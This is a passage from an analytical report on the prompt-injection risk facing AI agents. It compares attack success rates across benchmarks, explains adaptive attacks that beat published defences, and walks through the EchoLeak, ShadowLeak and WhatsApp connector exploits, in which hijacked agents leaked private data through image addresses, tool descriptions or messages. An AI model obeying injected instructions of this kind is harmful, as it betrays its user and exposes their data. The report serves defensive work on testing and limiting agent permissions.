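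A trend in attack success rates may not reflect changes in the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate rose by seven points, though neither company describes any change to the model. Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% would exaggerate Anthropic's lead, because Astra faced the larger set. The reported 4.8% is the better comparison, though Astra had its safeguards on and OpenAI doesn't state whether Opus 5 did.

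### Gemini and the models of late 2026

Google's progress is harder to follow. Gemini 3 Pro resisted reused attacks from the Arena much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the list of attacks favoured the newer model. Anthropic ran the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the Gray Swan benchmark but warned that the model's result wasn't comparable with the others, because contestants had developed the attacks against that model. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

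In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of test results for dozens of models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted injection best, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, iAfrica's summary of TechCrunch reporting. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind.

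These rates can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the tracker uses a second version of the benchmark. Rankings are a little more informative, since a harder test should raise every model's ASR. In the Arena, whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of 13 models to hijack and the Claude models were the hardest. Nine months later, two Gemini models were harder to hijack than Claude. The new version of the test alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in Google's ranking.

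Recently released models aren't necessarily robust. On the same test, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and iAfrica reports that such models were generally easier to manipulate. People who run one themselves also don't get the safeguards a company adds to its own service.

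Attackers are improving too, so a model can become more robust against last year's injections while facing better ones. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. This fits what Ye and colleagues found about writing style.

In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, people attacked 26 models and succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. They broke all 24 of the models that Gray Swan ranked, with success rates ranging from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's competitions collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these rates don't measure injection risk alone.

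### The trouble with developers testing their own models

Most of the evidence for progress comes from companies that benefit from reporting it. They choose the tests, the number of attempts and how they publish the results. In VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic reported on four settings for Opus 4.8 and, for several of them, showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test of known attacks on connectors to outside services. Meta had no system card for a closed model, and the comparison credited it only with AgentDojo.

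Companies also stop using tests once their models do too well on them, as Anthropic did with the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. OpenAI dropped its tests of connectors and of search and function calling for the same reason, and had already said when it announced GPT-Red that its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests. Dropping these tests is sensible, since a test that every new model passes can't show which is best, but it keeps each series of results short. Most of the comparisons in the table cover only two to four models and a few months.

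Retiring easy tests can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. If a company replaces a test whenever the ASR approaches zero, the ASR in its system cards may stay at around 5% for years while the models improve steadily.

Another problem is that a model may have been trained on attacks like those in the test. The Arena's organisers worked closely with the companies whose models they tested. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes designing the competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and employees of all three companies co-wrote the paper by Dziemian and colleagues. The organisers gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models, which is a responsible way to get weaknesses fixed. The later Gray Swan benchmark has new scenarios, but it grew out of the same series of competitions, so a developer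 that trained on the earlier attacks could have an advantage on the later ones.

That advantage would be partly real. Criminals copy attacks that have worked before, so a model that resists familiar techniques is safer handling ordinary email. But its score would overstate its resistance to new techniques, and a company with valuable data should worry most about attackers who invent them.

Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some attacks out of training. When OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that it hadn't used to generate training data. It doesn't describe a similar split for its injection test, which uses GPT-Red, a system whose attacks it also trains on. Anthropic's separate browser environments are better in this respect. Gray Swan keeps the items in its tracker private so that they don't end up in training data.

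Gray Swan is more independent than the developers, but it also works with them. In its announcement of the tracker, Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control over the findings. It also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan still published poor results for Nvidia's Nemotron model, which is some evidence that the partnership hasn't softened its reporting.

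Security companies have the opposite incentive, since they benefit when models look vulnerable, and their figures are much higher. Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios for the security company Alice, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor claims higher success rates than other benchmarks against every provider's best models. It also says its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker lists an ASR of 2.5% for that model, so the claim was out of date by December at the latest.

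The vendors' and developers' results can both be accurate, because a benchmark designed to find attacks that work will have a higher attack success rate than one that samples many kinds of attack. But the vendors' results make it unsafe to treat a developer's figure of 0.2% as the risk in a real office. The comparison between two generations on the same test is more trustworthy than either generation's absolute score, because a bias that affects both models equally cancels out. The effect of training on attacks similar to those in the test doesn't cancel out, since it usually benefits the newer model more.

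In OpenAI's tests of dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle their owners' email and other work, human attackers found weaknesses that automated attacks did not. Over 100 runs, GPT-Red sent the agents 16,600 malicious emails among twice as many harmless ones, and none succeeded. It then refined one email at a time after seeing the agent's response, and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts. Human attackers also failed with hidden instructions and malicious attachments, but they found some weaknesses in how the agents disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' rules in response and retested some of the scenarios. It acknowledged that some vulnerabilities remained at release, but judged them hard to exploit because they typically required considerable preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques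 spread over several applications.

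## What does a low success rate mean against an attacker who keeps trying?

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. When p is 1%, the attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success, and when p is 0.1%, 693. A model that is ten times as robust therefore forces the attacker to try about ten times as often. That is a real obstacle if each attempt costs money or might alert someone, but not if a script can send a thousand emails overnight.

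Measured rates climb more slowly than this formula predicts. The table compares measured and predicted rates for Claude Opus 4.5. The Gray Swan rows use figures from The Decoder for the older benchmark, which is based on Agent Red Teaming. The other rows use figures from Anthropic's system card for the automated attacker Shade against the model without extra safeguards.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | ASR, one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted ASR | Measured ASR |
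|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Coding, with extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Coding, without extended thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Computer use, without extended thinking | 0.71% | 200 | 76% | 28.6% |

The Gray Swan figures may include direct injection and jailbreaks as well as indirect injection. Anthropic's card has one chart for indirect injection alone and another for all three, and The Decoder doesn't specify which chart its figures come from.

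### Why success levels off

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose every attempt fails in 37% of the scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The average ASR is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, which almost exactly matches the measured figures. Attempts on the same scenario also tend to be similar, so if one fake notice from an administrator fails, a reworded copy will probably fail too.

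The close fit doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. A scenario in which one attempt in 5,000 succeeds would usually show no successes after 100 attempts. Gray Swan also drew the attacks from a pool that had worked on several models, so nobody was revising them to beat Opus 4.5. Anthropic expected determined attackers to do better if they had time to work on specific weaknesses.

The one-attempt rate understates the risk from repeated attempts, even though persistence helps less than the formula implies. Attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. A safeguard can also lower the one-attempt rate without stopping someone who keeps trying. In Anthropic's computer-use test of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, safeguards cut the ASR for a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. Within 200 attempts, Shade succeeded 92.9%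 of the time with the safeguards and 85.7% without them. The percentages fit a test with 14 scenarios, so the difference is only one scenario, but the safeguards gave no visible protection against repeated attempts.

Attempts can also add up across victims. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can hijack any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect about 20 hijacks. If the agents tend to fail together, the average stays the same but the actual number varies more.

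David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the failed attempts should be noticeable. But the victim's logs will contain none of these failures if the attacker practises on their own account with the same assistant and sends the victim only the version that succeeded.

### When the attacker can adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, ten for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks, against attackers who revised their attacks to suit each one. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

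In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, checked how well they worked and changed the most promising ones. One automated method used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. In another, a language model rewrote earlier attempts after reading the target's responses and a score from a second model, with up to 800 tries per scenario. A third method, which adjusted the text according to the target model's internal calculations, proved unreliable and was applied to only one defence. Human attackers also took part through a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

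The table shows the search attack's results for five of the defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data rather than instructions | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
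| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard, which scans incoming text | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor, Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON, which runs the agent twice | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Many of the successful injections were disguised as a prerequisite for the user's task, which also worked in WASP and CODEL. Repeating the user's request does little against this, because the injected step appears to be part of that request. These injections are also hard to filter. A note stating that company policy requires a certain email looks like ordinary office text, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block legitimate messages. PIGuard was the most effective of the five on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

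MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising a file. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats the outside text as their cause. Attackers who knew this wrote injections that took effect only during the first run. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack with no knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time.

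Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers know the defence's design and have plenty of computing power, as is standard in security research. Their search attack could also use a filter's confidence score, which someone attacking a stranger's inbox usually can't see. Their results therefore show that these defences can fail, but not how often ordinary criminals would beat them.

### Does the lesson apply to the newest models?

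A low success rate can be just as misleading for a model trained by a large laboratory as for the 12 defences, 11 of which came from academic papers or small security tools. Against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, the fixed attack never worked, but the adaptive one succeeded in three-quarters of the cases.

Successful searches typically took 58 tries against GPT-5 Mini, compared with 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues believe that running more searches in parallel would give a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too, though they did not test this.

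A model's training probably affects how well it resists an attacker who keeps trying. Meta-SecAlign's training uses attacks prepared in advance, and Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against its 70-billion-parameter model from 5% to 96% by adapting their attacks. They compare this with research on image classifiers, where training against fixed attacks also failed and only training against adaptive attacks produced meaningful robustness. GPT-Red and IH-Challenge use adaptive attackers during training, so Meta-SecAlign's failure is weaker evidence against models trained this way. Even for image classifiers, though, the protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training.

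Newer models have better results, but attacks can still succeed against them. Within 200 attempts, Shade's attacks succeeded in 10% of coding scenarios against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, compared with 70% against Sonnet 4.5. In computer use, they never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Anthropic responded by planning stronger attackers, and in the tests published with Opus 5, attacks succeeded in half of the computer-use scenarios against the later Opus 4.8. Opus 4.5's perfect result in computer use therefore seems to have depended partly on the attacker.

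An automated attacker's failure is also weak evidence that people would fail. Nasr and colleagues tested both on the same 29 scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the search had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search. The automated test might be informative for a company facing one attacker, but a popular product has to withstand the best of many attackers.

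The lesson therefore also applies to models, though in a weaker form. Training against adaptive attackers can make successful attacks rarer and more difficult, but a low success rate still depends on who was attacking and how long they had.

### How often do agents meet attacks?

The risk from repeated attempts depends on whether attackers make them. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Google first looked for familiar phrases, such as those telling an AI to ignore its instructions. Most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

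Only a small number of the genuine injections Google found were meant to steal data or delete files. These were mostly crude experiments, and Google did not see significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had already published. The other injections included pranks that told an assistant to change its tone, and instructions to include helpful context in a summary, promote a business or stay away from the site. One was meant to send agents to a page that never finished loading.

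The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no count of them, so the absolute increase could be small. The search could also miss attacks with unusual wording, and it excluded most social media as well as private channels such as email. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that, in the same week, the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of attacks in web pages.

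Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because agents are becoming more capable. In the past, a hijacked system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably, so attackers had little reason to try. This suggests that the incompetence observed in WASP protected users both by making hijacked agents fail and by discouraging attacks. Greater capability can therefore raise n, the number of injections an agent reads, even if the model becomes harder to hijack. Attackers can also use AI agents to produce injections more cheaply.

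A public challenge that drew many attackers had a more encouraging result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his test copy of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that all of the approximately 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and a few lines in its prompt told it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send out data because of something in an email. The challenge cost Irarrázaval $500 in model usage, and Google suspended his account because of the volume of messages.

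The attackers had little feedback. In the discussion thread *HackMyClaw* (hentrep, 2026), Irarrázaval explained that the assistant could send email but had instructions not to reply without his approval. Participants made about three attempts each and usually got no response, so most could not refine an attack as Nasr's competitors did. Willison was surprised by the result but cautioned that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too.

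### What can a rate of zero prove?

A test with zero successes can set an upper limit on the true success rate. If the rate is p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence upper limit of roughly 3/N. For 6,000 failures, the limit is 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts. An agent that received 10,000 similar attack emails a year could still expect up to five hijacks.

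That limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker can use others. For GPT-5 Mini, if the fixed attack template failed in all 80 cases, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3.7%, yet the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove it robust.

A near-zero success rate is still useful evidence that known attacks, copied without much skill, will rarely work. Google's findings suggest that such attacks make up most of what agents currently encounter on the public web. Buyers can also use the rate to compare models that faced the same attacks, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark. But a low rate can't guarantee that a model will resist a skilled person who wants the contents of one particular inbox.

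A guarantee would have to come from the system's design. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not change the plan, so an attack would fail however it was worded. Such defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read outside text before it can decide what to do.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

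In December 2025, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both gave pessimistic answers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI trained an automated attacker against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. In one attack it found, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office message, but an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks. It expects that repeating this process will reduce the risk substantially, but acknowledges that firm guarantees are difficult.

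David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can normally fix such a program, but David C doubts that they can fix a language model in the same way, since it has no built-in separation of data and instructions. He warns buyers about products that claim to stop injection. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Google's Gavish (2026) similarly rejects the idea that a company can solve the problem and move on.

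The more optimistic view rests on scores from 2026, such as the zero attack success rate with auto mode on that prompted The Decoder's headline about Opus 5. The case for calling prompt injection nearly solved is strongest for limited uses. If an assistant only summarises public web pages, an occasional hijack might produce a misleading summary, and a rate close to zero could be good enough, just as people already accept spam filters that sometimes fail.

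Willison (2025) rejects the argument that stopping 99% of attacks is acceptable because no security measure is perfect. The standard fix for SQL injection works fully when developers apply it correctly, and they can correct any mistakes they make in applying it. A defence that stops 99% of prompt injections has no equivalent fix for the remaining 1%, and at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed 63% of the time. This objection is strong when an attacker can easily repeat the attempt and a single success does serious harm, and weaker when neither is true.

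Schneier accepts that prompt injection can't be prevented in the general case and that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A commenter on his post disputed the first claim, arguing that the paper cited for it concerns jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is reasonable. David C's argument also concerns current language models, and the lack of a complete defence for them doesn't prove that no model could have one.

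A future architecture can't protect agents deployed now, though. David C's practical test is whether the system can tolerate the risk that remains after every available defence is in place. If it can't, he suggests, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

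## Why can an agent's permissions matter more than the choice of model?

David C's test is whether a system can tolerate the risk that remains after its defences are in place. An agent's owner can lower that risk without changing the model, by limiting what the agent can read and do. In the formula n × p × L, a more robust model lowers p, the chance that an injection succeeds. Tighter permissions lower L, the loss from a success, and can remove some kinds of loss. For example, an agent with no means of sending data out can't leak a file, even if an attacker can easily hijack it.

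L is an average over many kinds of harm, and an exact version of the claim has to separate them:

**expected loss = n × (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …)**

The expected harm from prompt injection is the sum of p × L over each kind of harm, such as sending out a file, deleting a message or misleading the user. Here p is the chance that an injection achieves that harm, and L is the harm's severity. A more robust model lowers the p's, though nobody can prove that any of them is zero. Removing a permission removes some terms from the sum, however large their p, and leaves the others unchanged. Permissions therefore matter more than the choice of model when the terms an owner can remove make up most of the total.

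Removing a permission is reliable only if software outside the model enforces it. A line in the prompt that forbids sending email is an instruction, which an injection may override. OpenAI similarly advises companies that their access controls must stay effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The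 customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

The compiler had rights from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was to make customers give the compiler the right to write to a file along with the file's name, so they could only name files they were already allowed to change. This would have worked without making the compiler any better at judging requests.

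An email agent similarly acts with its owner's rights, but anyone who can get text into the inbox can make requests of it. When it forwards a private file, the mail server checks only that the account may send mail. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells code security tools, applies Hardy's argument to agents and predicts that they will increase the number of confused deputies very quickly.

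A language model differs from Hardy's compiler in one way that favours choosing a better model. The compiler had no means of detecting a suspicious request, but a language model often detects that an injected instruction doesn't fit its task. When the model fails to detect this, the mail server still sends the file.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argued that users can only stay safe by never combining all three. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, never receives the injection, or cannot send the data out.

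Willison listed 14 products in which he had seen this kind of leak between April 2023 and February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. They included assistants from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, so the weakness wasn't limited to one company's models. The list can't show how often such attacks work, since it leaves out any products that resisted them, and all of the models on it are now old. But it does show that vendors fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by closing the route the data took out.

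An owner can easily leave a way for data to leak by accident, because any tool that loads a web address can send stolen data out inside the address. Users also combine tools from different sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services. Connectors that are harmless on their own can form the trifecta when combined, and no single vendor is responsible for the result. Sometimes a single connector has all three abilities, as with GitHub's official one, which could read public reports written by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

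Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three properties, a person should approve the agent's actions or another reliable check should validate them. Property C is broader than Willison's "way to send data out" because it also includes changing state, such as deleting a file or making a purchase, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

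Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack through a spam message. The owner can drop A by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, drop B by running it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its properties during a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then permanently losing the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

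Each option leaves some risk. An attacker might take over a trusted sender's account, an agent with no access to private data can still post spam, and one that can't send anything can still give its user a false summary. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms such as misinformation, and that it can fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. Meta also means the rule to apply only until research makes models reliable at detecting and refusing injections, so its case for limiting permissions depends on p staying well above zero.

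### An email agent on two models

The figures in this example are invented. An email agent reads 100 injections a year, of which 2% succeed on Model A and 0.2% on Model B. If the agent can write to any address, a successful injection costs $2,000 on average, mostly because private mail leaks. If it can write only to addresses its owner has written to before, and has no other way to send data out, the average cost is $50, from misleading summaries and misplaced messages.

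| Expected loss per year | Can write to new addresses | Can't write to new addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (2% succeed) | $4,000 | $100 |
| Model B (0.2% succeed) | $400 | $10 |

Switching to the more robust model cuts the loss by a factor of 10, while removing the permission cuts it by a factor of 40. The less robust model without the permission therefore results in a quarter of the loss of the more robust model with it.

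That result depends on the $50. Suppose the restricted agent can also delete files, so that a success still costs $500. Model A with the restriction then loses $1,000 a year, compared with $400 for Model B without it, and the model matters more. In general, removing a permission does more good than changing the model if

**L with the restriction / L without it < p for the better model / p for the worse one**

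When two models differ tenfold in attack success rate, removing a permission reduces expected damage more than switching to the safer model only if that permission accounts for more than 90% of the damage. Differences this large do exist. On the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate within 15 attempts was ten times that of Claude Opus 5. But an owner choosing between Opus 5 at 2.0% and Mythos 5 at 2.6% would gain more from removing any permission that accounts for over 23% of the damage than from choosing Opus 5. Once the choice has narrowed to the most robust models, changing permissions usually helps more than changing models.

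Permissions also matter more when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attacker wants one contract from the inbox and sends injections until one works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within 200 attempts is 98% against Model A and 33% against Model B, so Model B's tenfold advantage shrinks to threefold. Within 1,000 attempts, the attacker is almost certain to succeed against Model A and has an 86% chance against Model B. Real attempts tend to fail together, so Model B's advantage would probably last longer. But if the agent isn't permitted to email new addresses, it can't send the contract to one, whichever model it uses and however many attempts the attacker makes.

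### EchoLeak: a way out that nobody had counted

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the email referred to an ordinary subject, such as how the company trains new staff. When the employee later asked Copilot about that subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

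In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) traced how the data got out. Copilot couldn't send email. The data left in the address of an image that Copilot included in its answer, as in the attack on Superhuman. Three defences failed. A filter for injections missed the attacker's email, which read like a message to a person. Another filter, which removed outside links from Copilot's answers, didn't recognise one way of writing them. A browser rule allowed images only from approved domains, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch content from anywhere.

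Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so the same email would have put far more data at risk in a finance director's account than in a trainee's. Withholding the ability to send email still left a way for data to get out, because displaying an image can also send data. Restricting permissions reduces the risk of an effect, such as data leaving the company, to zero only if the owner blocks every route to that effect.

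The official severity ratings of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, also differ over the damage. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists a score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Both gave the flaw the same sub-score, 3.9, for how easily an attacker could exploit it. Microsoft rated the impact higher because it judged that the harm extended beyond the flawed component and included limited tampering with data.

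Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production system. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so the thefts happened only in research, and Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, pointed out that similar leaks had already appeared in a dozen products. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included stripping some links and images from incoming content and, reportedly, an option to keep outside communications away from Copilot in certain contexts. Neither change relied on the model refusing the injected instructions, though a more robust model might have done so.

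A leak can be hard to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, which used an email with hidden text to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find private data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might not appear in any log on the user's computer or company network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

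### A connector that could read and send WhatsApp messages

In April 2025, Invariant Labs, a company that develops security tools for agents, showed what an attacker could do with a single connector. Its demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The connector let the agent list the user's WhatsApp chats, read messages and send new ones.

In one experiment, the user had also installed a tool from the attacker that supplied a fact of the day. An agent reads a tool's description to learn how to use it. After the user approved the tool, the attacker replaced its harmless description with one containing an injection. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the attacker's phone number without calling the attacker's tool.

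The other experiment needed no malicious tool. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection. The agent read it while listing recent chats, then leaked the phone numbers of the user's contacts. Invariant Labs found this version somewhat harder and had to adapt the injection to its context. One explanation it offers is that instruction hierarchy training makes models less likely to follow instructions in tool outputs than in tool descriptions. If so, the training made the attack harder but didn't prevent it.

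The connector alone supplied the whole trifecta: messages from strangers, access to private chats, and the ability to send messages to any number. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the thefts because the agent read the messages after decryption and sent the stolen data as an ordinary WhatsApp message. Isolating the attacker's tool from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the attack relied only on the tool's description. If the connector had refused to message numbers outside the user's contacts, both thefts would have failed, though an attacker who was already a contact could still have succeeded.

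Cursor did ask the user to approve the outgoing message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, and the user had to scroll right to see the stolen data. Invariant Labs gave no success rate, and the models it attacked are now well out of date, but the route has remained useful to attackers. *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (Harvey, 2026) describes a later attack by SafeBreach Labs in which Google's Gemini assistant read a WhatsApp notification, followed the instructions hidden in it and leaked the user's data.

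### Harm that needs no spare permission

An owner can remove only the permissions that a task doesn't need. The Arena's urgent-email agent could mark messages as read, and attackers tried to use this ability to hide a contract deadline from its user. If the agent's job includes managing unread mail, the owner can't remove that ability without losing the feature. The AI graders that Wanjura and colleagues tested are an even clearer case, because a grader must be able to give marks.

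For harm like this, choosing a more resistant model reduces the expected loss, but restricting the addresses the agent can write to doesn't. Suppose the email agent receives 20 injections a year that tell it to bury an important message, and each success costs $10,000. The expected loss is $4,000 a year on Model A and $400 on Model B, with or without the address restriction.

False answers are another harm that can occur even with tight permissions. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Willison welcomed it in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* because it removes one part of the trifecta without relying on an AI system's judgment. However, OpenAI warned that an injection in a web page or file could still affect ChatGPT's behavior and the accuracy of its answers. For someone using ChatGPT to research a medicine or an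 investment, a distorted answer could be worse than a leak.

The security documentation for OpenClaw, the personal assistant that thousands of emails failed to break in Irarrázaval's challenge, recommends the latest and best tier of model for any bot that can run tools or access files and networks. It advises against older, weaker or smaller models for agents with tools or inboxes open to strangers, and calls model choice the "first and cheapest layer" of defence.

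They support this advice with the Arena's results for three Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but across all 13 models there, capability was only weakly related to robustness. Owners would do better to choose the model that best resists injection in tests, even if another model scores higher on general benchmarks.

OpenClaw's developers advise owners to keep strict controls, even with a strong model, wherever they couldn't accept the damage from a successful attack. They recommend that anyone who has to use a smaller model compensate with read-only tools, isolation from the rest of the computer and minimal access to files. They consider a small model usually fine for an assistant that only chats, has no tools and reads only trusted input. This advice fits the formula because it allows a higher p where L is low.

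Owners can also limit some harm without removing the permission that allows it. An email agent could list every message it marks as read, so that its user can find the contract deadline in time, and a payments agent could have a spending cap. These measures lower L, but the list helps only if someone reads it, and the cap doesn't stop payments below it.

This part of the problem is likely to grow as people give agents more consequential work. A bookkeeping agent has to read invoices from strangers, see the company's accounts and make payments. Meta concedes that some of the uses people most want will be hard to fit into the Rule of Two, such as background agents, for which asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

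### Do people give capable agents more access?

The choice of model can affect permissions, although the comparison so far has treated them as separate decisions. An owner who trusts a model may give it more freedom, and the extra access can offset some of the safety the model provides.

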